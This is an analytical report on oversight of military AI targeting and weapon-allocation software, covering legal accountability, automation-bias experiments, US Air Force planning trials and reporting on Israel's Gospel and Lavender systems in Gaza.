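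The two positions are largely compatible. Schmitt is right that no gap in the law allows a commander to skip precautions because software made the plan. Dorsey and Bo are concerned with whether people working at the software's speed can still take those precautions, and no one can establish that from a legal text. Liu (2024), in *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight*, sees a lack of regulatory oversight and ambiguity in the law, and calls for more transparency and a clearer, broader legal framework. For allocation tools, the lack of transparency is probably the larger obstacle, because outsiders who don't know a tool's settings cannot tell whether planners followed even a clear rule.

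### Three options for governments

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to deal with decision-support systems internationally.

Governments could add decision-support tools to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade discussing human control, so they would not have to start afresh. But decision support ranges from maintenance schedules to target lists, so the talks would either become too broad to achieve much or cover only the tools closest to autonomous weapons. Narrower talks would probably include software such as Fire Weaver and leave out a program that plans the next day's air raid.

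A second possibility is a separate process. It could draw on experience with AI in fields such as medicine and policing, and examine surveillance and human rights, which the Geneva talks have mostly neglected. It would need new money and expertise, and governments might take years to agree on what to discuss. Its rules could also contradict those for autonomous weapons, since a single system, such as the Patriot, can belong to either category depending on its settings.

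Governments could also rely on general discussions of military AI instead of treating decision support separately. This is the most flexible option and the easiest to agree on, but the results would probably be too general to help an officer who has to set a harm limit.

Blanchard and Bruun regard all three options as defensible and leave the choice to political appetite, recommending only that governments consider whether a dedicated process is needed. They criticise the Geneva talks for being mostly neutral about technology, since the talks may therefore overlook problems peculiar to AI. For allocation tools, this neutrality could be an advantage, because a solver built on ordinary mathematics may not count as AI. A process limited to "AI-enabled" systems could leave it out, even though it makes the same trade-offs as a program that has learned from data.

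### Responsibility for a flawed plan

In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask who is criminally responsible when AI leads people into a targeting mistake, and list programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders and their superiors. They see a particular danger in systems where a human is the decision-maker in name only.

Suppose a headquarters goes to war using a tool whose weight on civilian harm is still zero, a setting the developer used for testing. The tool assigns the large bomb to the warehouse, and the screen shows two expected civilian deaths because the data omit most of the people in the flats. An officer approves the plan within a few minutes, and the strike kills 12 people who would have survived if the tool had assigned the small bombs, which were available.

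The state is the easiest to hold responsible in law. Its armed forces act on its behalf, and Schmitt points out that it answers for them even when they exceed their orders. A claimant would have to show that the strike broke a rule, for instance because planners could feasibly have chosen smaller bombs, but not that anyone intended to harm civilians. Finding a court is harder, because international courts generally need the state's consent to hear such a case.

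Convicting the officer of a war crime would require much more. At the International Criminal Court, which neither Israel nor the United States has joined, a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer intentionally launched the attack knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. Carelessness is not enough. A screen showing two deaths is evidence that the officer did not know the harm would be excessive. The court's statute also does not make failing to take precautions a separate crime.

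The court's definition of the crime also makes conviction harder because it requires the accused to have made the value judgement about excessive harm, based on the information available at the time. An officer who left that judgement to the tool could argue that he or she never made it. On that reading, an officer who thought less about a plan would be harder to convict. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter, holding that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That might help a prosecutor if an officer approved the tool's plans knowing that it ignored civilian harm.

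A superior commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them. But this form of responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the approving officer lacked the necessary knowledge, there may be no such crime, even if the superior bought the tool, set the pace and cut the review to five minutes.

It is harder still to convict a developer of assisting a war crime. A prosecutor would generally have to show that the developer knew about the crime or meant to help it, and a default setting chosen two years earlier for a test version is poor evidence of either. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as the "many hands" problem, in which a result reflects the choices of many people at different times. Responsibility is also harder to establish when nobody can fully explain the system. A plain solver is easier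 to examine, because an investigator can rerun the night's plan with a different weight on harm.

Military discipline can cover conduct that falls short of a war crime. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, but a prosecutor would still have to establish what the duty was. An officer who ignored a written instruction to check every strike within 100 metres of a home would be liable to punishment. If the regulations required only that a human approve the plan, an officer who approved it without checking those strikes could truthfully claim to have complied.

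## Experiments and military trials on following machine recommendations

Researchers can test directly whether people catch bad recommendations by giving them a machine's advice, making some of it wrong and recording what they do. Most of these studies use students and simple tasks. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested planning software with military staff on work much closer to Fire Factory's. Its published results cover the speed and quality of the software's plans, but not how well people check them.

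### Measuring influence

The simplest measures are how often people accept a recommendation and how often they switch to it after first choosing something else. Neither rate means much alone, because sensible people accept good advice. Suppose a tool proposes 100 pairings of targets and weapons, 10 of them flawed, and three officers review them.

| Officer | Pairings accepted | Flawed pairings caught (of 10) | Sound pairings rejected (of 90) |
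|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Checks the building records | 88 | 8 | 4 |

The officer who checks the records catches four times as many flaws as the one who rejects pairings at random, although the latter accepts the fewest pairings and might look the most independent.

Real flaws in a machine's recommendations are often unknown, so researchers plant errors. They might assign a large bomb to a warehouse beside flats when small ones are available, mix this recommendation in with ordinary ones, and see whether the reviewer objects. Estimating the catch rate reliably takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The errors also have to resemble real ones. Most planners would notice a bomb too heavy for its aircraft, but most would miss an outdated record of who lives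 in a building.

Comparing plans made with and without the tool can reveal influence even when nobody makes a mistake. For a single number, psychologists use the "weight of advice":

$$\frac{\text{final choice} - \text{initial choice}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial choice}}$$

If a commander first wants 30 strikes, the tool proposes 45 and the commander approves 42, the commander has moved 12/15 of the way to the tool's number, so the weight is 0.8.

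To measure how closely a team's whole plan follows the software's, researchers can count the targets that get the same weapon at the same hour in both. They also need a baseline, since people working without the software will agree with it on some targets. If unaided teams match the tool on 25 of 45 targets, and teams that have seen its plan match it on 43, seeing the plan accounts for about 18.

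### Redirecting missiles in flight

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran some of the earliest experiments on allocating weapons. In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert from its original target.

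In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering undergraduates to choose, on paper, which missile to redirect to a new target. The students had first trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz that six others failed. Their sheet listed the missiles, the targets and the minutes left to redirect each missile. Each student did one trial with only these data and another in which shaded circles ranked three candidate missiles by how well they suited the new target. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because it ignored a piece of intelligence they had received.

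Students decided faster with the ranking, but their answers were no more accurate overall. Those given a wrong ranking chose the wrong missile more often than those given a correct ranking. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 40 experiments (p = 0.024).

The result is suggestive but not strong. The extra intelligence may itself have made the problem harder, and Cummings and Guerlain do not report separately how students without the ranking handled it. They also compared what appear to be different groups of students using a statistical test meant for paired answers. They caution that the result does not establish cause and effect.

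Cummings and Guerlain nevertheless changed the design. In the next prototype, the software would find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead but leave the choice among them to the operator. They preferred this because an operator may have information that the algorithm lacks, such as an intelligence forecast that another target will soon appear.

A ten-level scale from 1978 describes how much of a decision is automated. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. An allocation tool whose approved plan goes straight to the pilots is roughly at level 5. A hypothetical tool that sends orders unless an officer objects within five minutes would be at level 6. A person has the final say at both levels, but at level 6 the attack goes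 ahead if that person does nothing.

Research on pilots supports the same conclusion. Cummings and Guerlain cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on how pilots handle ice forming on aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the state of the aircraft rather than tell the pilot what to do.

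### Planning a strike with different amounts of automation

*Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (Cummings and Bruni, 2010) compared three ways for people and software to share the task of matching Tomahawk missiles on ships and submarines to a set of missions. The participants were 20 US Navy personnel of the kind who would use such software.

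One interface left the matching to the planner, while the software sorted the data and flagged incompatible pairs. A second added an "Automatch" button. The planner chose and ranked the criteria, and the software searched for a solution. The planner could then edit the solution or search again with other criteria. The third relied more on the software, replacing the data tables with graphics and letting the planner adjust only a few criteria.

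Planners performed about equally well with the manual and mixed interfaces, and significantly worse with the software-led one. But the software-led interface also looked different, so its graphics may explain some of the gap. After considering other measures too, Cummings and Bruni concluded that no arrangement was clearly best and that the choice depends on trade-offs involving factors such as the planner's workload.

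The manual interface might do much worse with thousands of targets, which nobody could match by hand. The mixed interface is more relevant to tools like Fire Factory because it shows that planners can steer an automatic search without losing performance. It resembles a tool that lets the commander set a limit on civilian harm and ask for a new plan.

Time pressure makes people more likely to turn to the software. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested a related program called StrikeView, which could also match missiles to missions automatically. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly MIT students. There were more missions than missiles, and participants had five minutes to plan. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan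 again.

The odds of using the automatic matching were twice as high in the scenario with the new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of using it to 67%. Performance did not differ significantly, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in an experiment with 16 people.

The software's solutions always met the hard constraints, such as warhead type, but were usually not optimal. Some students refused to use it for that reason, and they seemed to struggle most when the priorities changed. An experienced US Air Force officer, used to planning flights with a computer, considered the software's answer "good enough". The participant with the best score under time pressure also trusted the software, but changed one pair of missiles in its plan after the new orders arrived.

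Relying on the tool was reasonable in this experiment, since its plans were valid and time was short. But without any invalid plans, the experiment cannot show whether people in a hurry would have noticed one. The experiment's scores also rested on value judgements of the kind built into any allocation tool. High-, medium- and low-priority missions counted for 60, 30 and 10, and civilian harm did not count.

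### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military task. In 2022 the researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether its source had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

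People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Across the full sample, people were especially likely to switch their answers when the source had supposedly been well tested.

In May 2025 researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the comparison group.

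These rates probably understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, and members of the public 52%. If first answers were about as accurate in the easier rounds, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up roughly 11% of the time, and members of the public roughly 35%.

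Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers, so many members of the public barely did better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by following a machine that is said to be well tested, so calling this a bias is a little harsh. However, the gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

The study also reports that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the AI confirmed the cadet's first answer. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should produce about 524 trials with such advice. Kahn and colleagues included 516, so they seem to have analysed nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed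 would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as well tested, 8.5% of the time against 4.6%. The younger members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-judged trust, and in real life a tested system usually deserves more confidence. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether a particular answer was right. A headquarters that calls its allocation tool "extensively tested" may therefore make officers less likely to question its recommendations, including the wrong ones.

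Military training is only one possible reason for the difference between the groups. The cadets took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people, and nearly all of them came from one country. They also volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit. The study is evidence against the idea that military people inevitably defer to machines, but it tested cadets in a classroom, without the pressure of war.

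The task was also simpler than reviewing a strike plan. Participants could check the AI independently because they could see the aircraft and a guide to its features, while an officer looking at a plan cannot see whether a family has moved into the warehouse. The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning, for example when an officer never asks about the bakery because nothing on the screen mentions it.

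### Surveys of military trust

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but also more cautious. The share of cadets who found AI exciting exceeded the share who did not by 79.5 percentage points, compared with 61.6 points among the public. But cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than people, by 6.9 points, while the public was more likely to agree, by 26.6 points.

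Kahn and colleagues cite similar findings from other surveys of the American military by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how it should be used and overseen.

Surveys like these are weak evidence of how people will respond to a machine's advice. The cadets and the public reported similar trust, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the public followed bad advice more than twice as often. Participants' beliefs about AI also did not predict who would follow its advice.

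Some military personnel have the opposite problem and ignore useful software. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that a senior Pentagon official said in 2025 that less than 2% of the department's three million people used AI in their work. In an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he thought it would endanger him. Distrust of a planning tool can also harm civilians if an officer rejects its plan to use small bombs and uses larger ones instead.

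### Remedies for over-reliance

Participants in the aircraft experiments had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and were then reminded of that answer. This probably helped them resist bad advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show how much it helped. People who see a plan before forming their own view may follow it more often than the 8% or 18% in those experiments.

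An officer cannot plan 45 strikes by hand before opening the software's plan, but could first write down a limit on civilian harm and choose weapons for the five targets closest to homes. The software could then show where its plan differs from those choices. This would take a few minutes and produce a record of what the officer thought before seeing the plan.

The students in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment saw three ranked missiles rather than one, and still made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong. The experiment did not test showing alternatives without a ranking, which might leave people freer to choose. The Tomahawk prototype made no recommendation, so its users had nothing to defer to, but this approach works only if there are few enough options for a person to compare.

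**Explaining the recommendation.** In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants understood and trusted a simple written explanation of the algorithm better than a flowchart or annotated tables. They adjusted their trust to how reliable the software was, but their performance still suffered, possibly because they started from its wrong answer when working out their own. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

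CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it. It also finds that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. The West Point result is encouraging, but showing that training caused it would require an experiment in which only some cadets received the training.

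Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, preferred narrow uses of AI at first because people would still have a good idea of what the answer should look like. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that he described a "sweet point" between the complexity of a problem and a person's ability to connect inputs with outputs. Choosing a bomb for one warehouse may be within that range, but dividing scarce bombs among thousands of targets probably is not, because the best bomb for each target depends on the choices made for all the others.

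Researchers have mostly studied these remedies on single decisions and have published little evidence on how they affect the review of a complete strike plan.

### The Air Force trials of 2025

The US Air Force held three two-week trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas in 2025. Companies and military programmers built planning tools, and military staff tried them in simulated combat.

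In DASH 1, American and Canadian staff first worked through a scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force reported that with AI, decisions were seven times faster and there were three times as many valid solutions. An Air Force colonel said the machines' error rate was "on par with human error".

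Because the staff used AI only in the later scenario, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Boussemart and colleagues alternated the order of their scenarios to control for practice, and found that people did better in whichever came second. Practice alone is unlikely to make a team seven times faster, but it could explain some of the extra valid solutions.

In July and August 2025, DASH 2 tested the task closest to Fire Factory's, choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. The Air Force calls this task "match effectors". According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced answers in under ten seconds, about as accurately as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

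Nobody can review so many options. At 30 seconds each, 300 options would take two and a half hours and 6,000 would take 50 hours. In practice, an officer would see only the few options that the software ranked highest. So many options give a commander more choice only if the commander can search them, for instance by asking for every plan that uses no large bombs near homes.

Many of the options may also have been unusable. The department said that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, 90 out of 300 options would be invalid.

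Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, gave a less favourable account than the press release. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the AI plans would have worked. For example, he described software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which could stop it working. He blamed the two-week development period, which left no time for proper checks, and said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

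Both accounts can be true if people also make many mistakes, in which case accuracy "on par" with theirs is not reassuring. A reviewer might miss an error like the one in the weather example, because the target, weapon and aircraft all look reasonable and the pairing fails only because of a forecast that may be on another screen.

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved from matching weapons to producing whole courses of action, for tasks such as planning an air strike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. American, British and Canadian staff took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force article, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. The software took less than a minute and considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces.

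### What the 97% figure shows

The large gap between 97% and 48% is good evidence that software can produce workable plans faster than tired people facing an unfamiliar problem, but weaker evidence that software plans better than experienced staff doing their usual work.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the trials, gave several reasons for the human planners' weaker performance. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people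 forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best software did not.

The company with the best tool had also cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real war, a headquarters would have to do the same work on data that change every hour. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan forces could carry out.

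Comparing the best tool with typical human output also favours the software. If six equally good tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time, and evaluators judge 30 plans from each, the highest score will probably be about 93% by luck alone. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores, the best human team's score, or the number of plans it evaluated.

The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused the software to make mistakes in DASH 2. Henley reports that organisers instead introduced weather effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay, by hand. The 97% figure therefore does not show that the tools could now avoid sending infrared weapons into cloud.

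Neither article defines "viable and tactically valid". The factors Ohlund listed do not include civilian harm, so a plan that dropped a large bomb beside the flats might have counted as valid if the aircraft had enough fuel and the bomb would destroy the warehouse. The scores do not measure whether a plan would have met the legal duty to take precautions.

Published DASH results do not include how often operators caught bad recommendations, and measuring the quality of the software's plans, however accurately, would not show what happens when a person reviews them. The planners' low score could suggest that they would also be poor reviewers, since people who know too little about electronic warfare to make a workable plan may not recognise an unworkable one. But spotting a flaw is often easier than avoiding every flaw, particularly with more than a few minutes to look.

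Reviewing also becomes harder in some ways as the software improves. If 97 of 100 plans are sound, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones will turn down about five good plans and at most three bad ones, and may sensibly stop objecting. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

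Participants came to trust the tools during DASH 3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good basis for further work. Her description suggests that she was still correcting the software, as users of a decision-support system are supposed to do. A two-week trial cannot show whether she would still correct it after a month in which nearly every plan was fine.

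### Trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial, called MASH, that linked tools from different companies. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one tool identified and categorised possible entities, another matched them to the best available capabilities, and a third produced courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team now had time for five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund said analysis was continuing but early trends resembled those of the previous trials. The article gives no accuracy figures.

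Linking tools compounds their errors. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 91% of the time. At 90% each, the figure falls to 73%. An officer who sees only the final courses of action may struggle to tell that the first tool misidentified a vehicle, because the later tools will have planned a sensible attack on it. A person who checks the identification before the next tool starts could stop the error, but the check would slow the process.

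Ohlund said the aim was to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions" faster than before. In the agenda-setting model, whoever writes the menu has power over the person who chooses from it, unless that person can ask for something else. The published results do not show how often commanders in these trials asked for an option not on the menu.

The most recent DASH, which ended around the start of September 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that researchers collected data on workload, and that one of the trial's leaders said well-designed tools can free up operators' mental capacity. Edwards does not say whether operators used that capacity to check recommendations or to handle more tasks, though Sochia's account of MASH suggests the latter.

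The Air Force could measure how often teams catch the software's errors without changing these trials much, since they already bring together the software, trained operators and evaluators who can judge a plan. Organisers could plant known errors in the recommendations and have half of the teams set their own priorities before seeing the software's plan. To distinguish reliably between a 50% catch rate and an 80% one, they would need about 40 planted errors in each group, or eight teams with five errors each. They would need more if some teams were much better than others. Some of the errors would have to be ones that operators could discover only by looking outside the tool, such as a plan that overlooks forecast cloud or a family living in a warehouse office.

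## What wartime reporting from Gaza and Ukraine shows about human review

The most detailed wartime testimony about how soldiers review software's output comes from Gaza and concerns Gospel and Lavender, which nominate targets. No officer quoted in the main investigations describes approving a strike plan from Fire Factory or Lochem. The testimony therefore applies to allocation tools only by inference, as evidence of how one army handled software's recommendations under pressure.

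### The claims about Gospel and Lavender

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published *A mass assassination factory* in November 2023, drawing on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. A former officer said that a person looks over each target before an attack but need not spend long on it. Another source, who had worked in the army's targets division, said they worked through a checklist and had no time to examine a target in depth. The army judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

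The IDF (2024) replied in a statement that June, last updated in October 2026. It says Gospel only points analysts to objects worth investigating. By its account, the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

The military used to make stronger claims about Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told Ynet that the machine produced 100 targets a day in 2021. The difference may be partly in wording, since a general proud of the system could use "target" for what a lawyer would call a lead.

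+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on accounts from six intelligence officers, who said that the Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The sources said that the army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the raw intelligence.

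A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, for example by listening to a voice, and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

The 20 seconds covered only target approval. B. said that permission to strike still depended on an assessment of civilian harm. More time for the same check would have achieved little. Listening for a man's voice could catch women, whom the army assumed Lavender had marked by mistake. But according to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the check could not tell one man from another.

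If 10% of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700, but the sample is a poor guide to the whole list. B. said that on days with too few targets the army lowered the score needed for an attack, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Accuracy measured at one threshold may not hold at a lower one. Another source said that Lavender's training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly marked.

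The military told +972 that no such kill list existed and that an analyst had to verify each target independently. The IDF statement describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for an attack.

According to the same +972 sources, a third program, Where's Daddy, tracked marked people and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. The sources said the army usually attacked them at home, at night, because they were easier to find there. The military told +972 that it attacks only military targets and operatives, and that Hamas places both among civilians. The June 2024 statement does not mention Where's Daddy.

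### Later investigations

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, is the fullest later account. It is based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets.

Their findings support parts of both accounts. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases of suspects' phone numbers and home addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. This is closer to the military's description than to +972's description of a scoring machine. But three officers said that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant solely because Lavender listed him. Other units waited until they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military denied that relying on Lavender alone was policy, and said superiors would have overruled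 any analyst who did so.

The military's statement and the officers' accounts can both be accurate, because the statement describes what regulations allow and the officers describe what units did. An army can require independent verification from all its units but get it from only some. The same uncertainty applies to the official assurance about Fire Factory's plans.

The Associated Press article *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that an intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but a quick review could miss such errors because listening to the original call takes an extra step.

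Another officer told the AP that the targeting system had misread an exam list of at least 1,000 high school students as a list of potential fighters. The only incriminating evidence in the students' files was the list itself, a spreadsheet titled "finals". The officer caught the mistake because the files included the spreadsheet, so he could check the basis for the suspicion. A reviewer cannot make a similar check on a strike plan that lists only a building, a bomb and an hour.

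The military has repeatedly pointed to the number of people involved. Officials told the AP, in a story carried by The Durango Herald, that several layers of humans always take part. An intelligence official told The Washington Post, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the data systems. A RUSI commentary from early in the war adds that military lawyers must approve every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza* (Serhan, 2024) is among the reports that officers sometimes deferred to the software. These accounts are compatible because a signature from each layer shows that somebody took responsibility without showing what they looked at.

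### Commanders' rules and software's recommendations

The testimony lets us distinguish the rules commanders set, such as how many civilians a strike may endanger, from the recommendations software made, such as which man to attack. Public criticism often overlooks this distinction and blames "AI" for the deaths in Gaza as a whole.

Commanders loosened the rules for strikes before the army adopted Lavender's list wholesale. According to Kingsley, at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 the military leadership let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached 10. +972's sources put the new limit for junior suspects at 15 or 20, and said the army adopted Lavender's list wholesale about two weeks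 after the war began. That adoption therefore cannot have caused the higher limit, although the army was already using other software, including Gospel.

A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials described it as a precaution to cap the number of strikes, while Michael Schmitt, the West Point law professor, told the Times that officers might read it as a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days later. An allocation tool with this daily limit would have stopped adding strikes once the total reached 500, but without it, the tool could have continued until no aircraft were left to assign.

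B. told +972 that after the first week, commanders cut the limit for a strike on a junior suspect from 15 civilians to five. This made attacks "really difficult", he said, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. He said commanders later raised the limit again. This is one officer's recollection, without figures, but it suggests that changing the limit was enough to rule out many strikes on the same kind of suspect.

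The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said they were lawful. In its statement, the IDF said its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike and do not permit attacks by category. +972's sources said officers applied the fixed limits to all junior suspects without weighing each case.

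Commanders' rules also shaped the choice of bomb. Three of +972's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs to kill junior suspects marked by Lavender, because guided ones were expensive and scarce. The army would therefore leave a junior suspect alone if he lived in a high-rise, where it would have needed a guided bomb to destroy a single floor. If he lived in a building with only a few floors, it could use an unguided bomb and bring down the whole building, which made the attack more deadly for his family.

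Kingsley also reported a shortage, citing two officers who said that by November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. Two senior officials said the air force had used one-ton bombs to destroy whole office towers when a smaller munition could have killed the target. The military replied that the laws of war always governed its choice of munitions, and a senior officer said it needed heavy bombs to reach tunnels.

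None of these sources attributes the choice of bomb to software. But an allocation tool could easily apply the rule they describe if it gave junior suspects a low value and guided bombs a high cost. It would then propose unguided bombs for thousands of low-rise houses, and an officer reviewing one night's plan would see only sensible savings. Commanders would have made the choice, and the software would have applied it far more consistently than a tired planning staff could.

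According to 17 soldiers and officials, intelligence officers routinely estimated civilian harm using a simple model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one. The officers typically assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as the neighbourhood around it.

On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 people had lived before the war. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. If four fifths of the neighbourhood had left, the model would have estimated that about three people were in the house, which is within even a limit of five civilians. Two surviving brothers said that 52 people were inside, because relatives had taken refuge there, and that at least 42 died.

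Officers sometimes checked more carefully by tracing the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said officers often lacked the time or resources for this, especially for low-ranking targets. At the pace of the first weeks, spending one hour on each target would have occupied about 54 people working eight-hour shifts. Hundreds of intelligence officers were working on targets, though many may have lacked the necessary equipment or training. The shortage of time was therefore partly a result of how commanders used their staff.

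### Did targets arrive faster than the air force could strike them?

In early 2024, The Jerusalem Post reported that a colonel identified as "S" had said the military could add new targets faster than it disposed of old ones. A former senior officer later told the newspaper that on some days the military had 400 new targets and hit half of them the same day. He said that in 2009 it would find only 50 to 100 in a year.

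If people had approved all 400 targets, the order of priority determined which half the air force attacked that day. After ten such days, 2,000 approved targets would remain unattacked, unless some had lapsed or analysts had withdrawn them.

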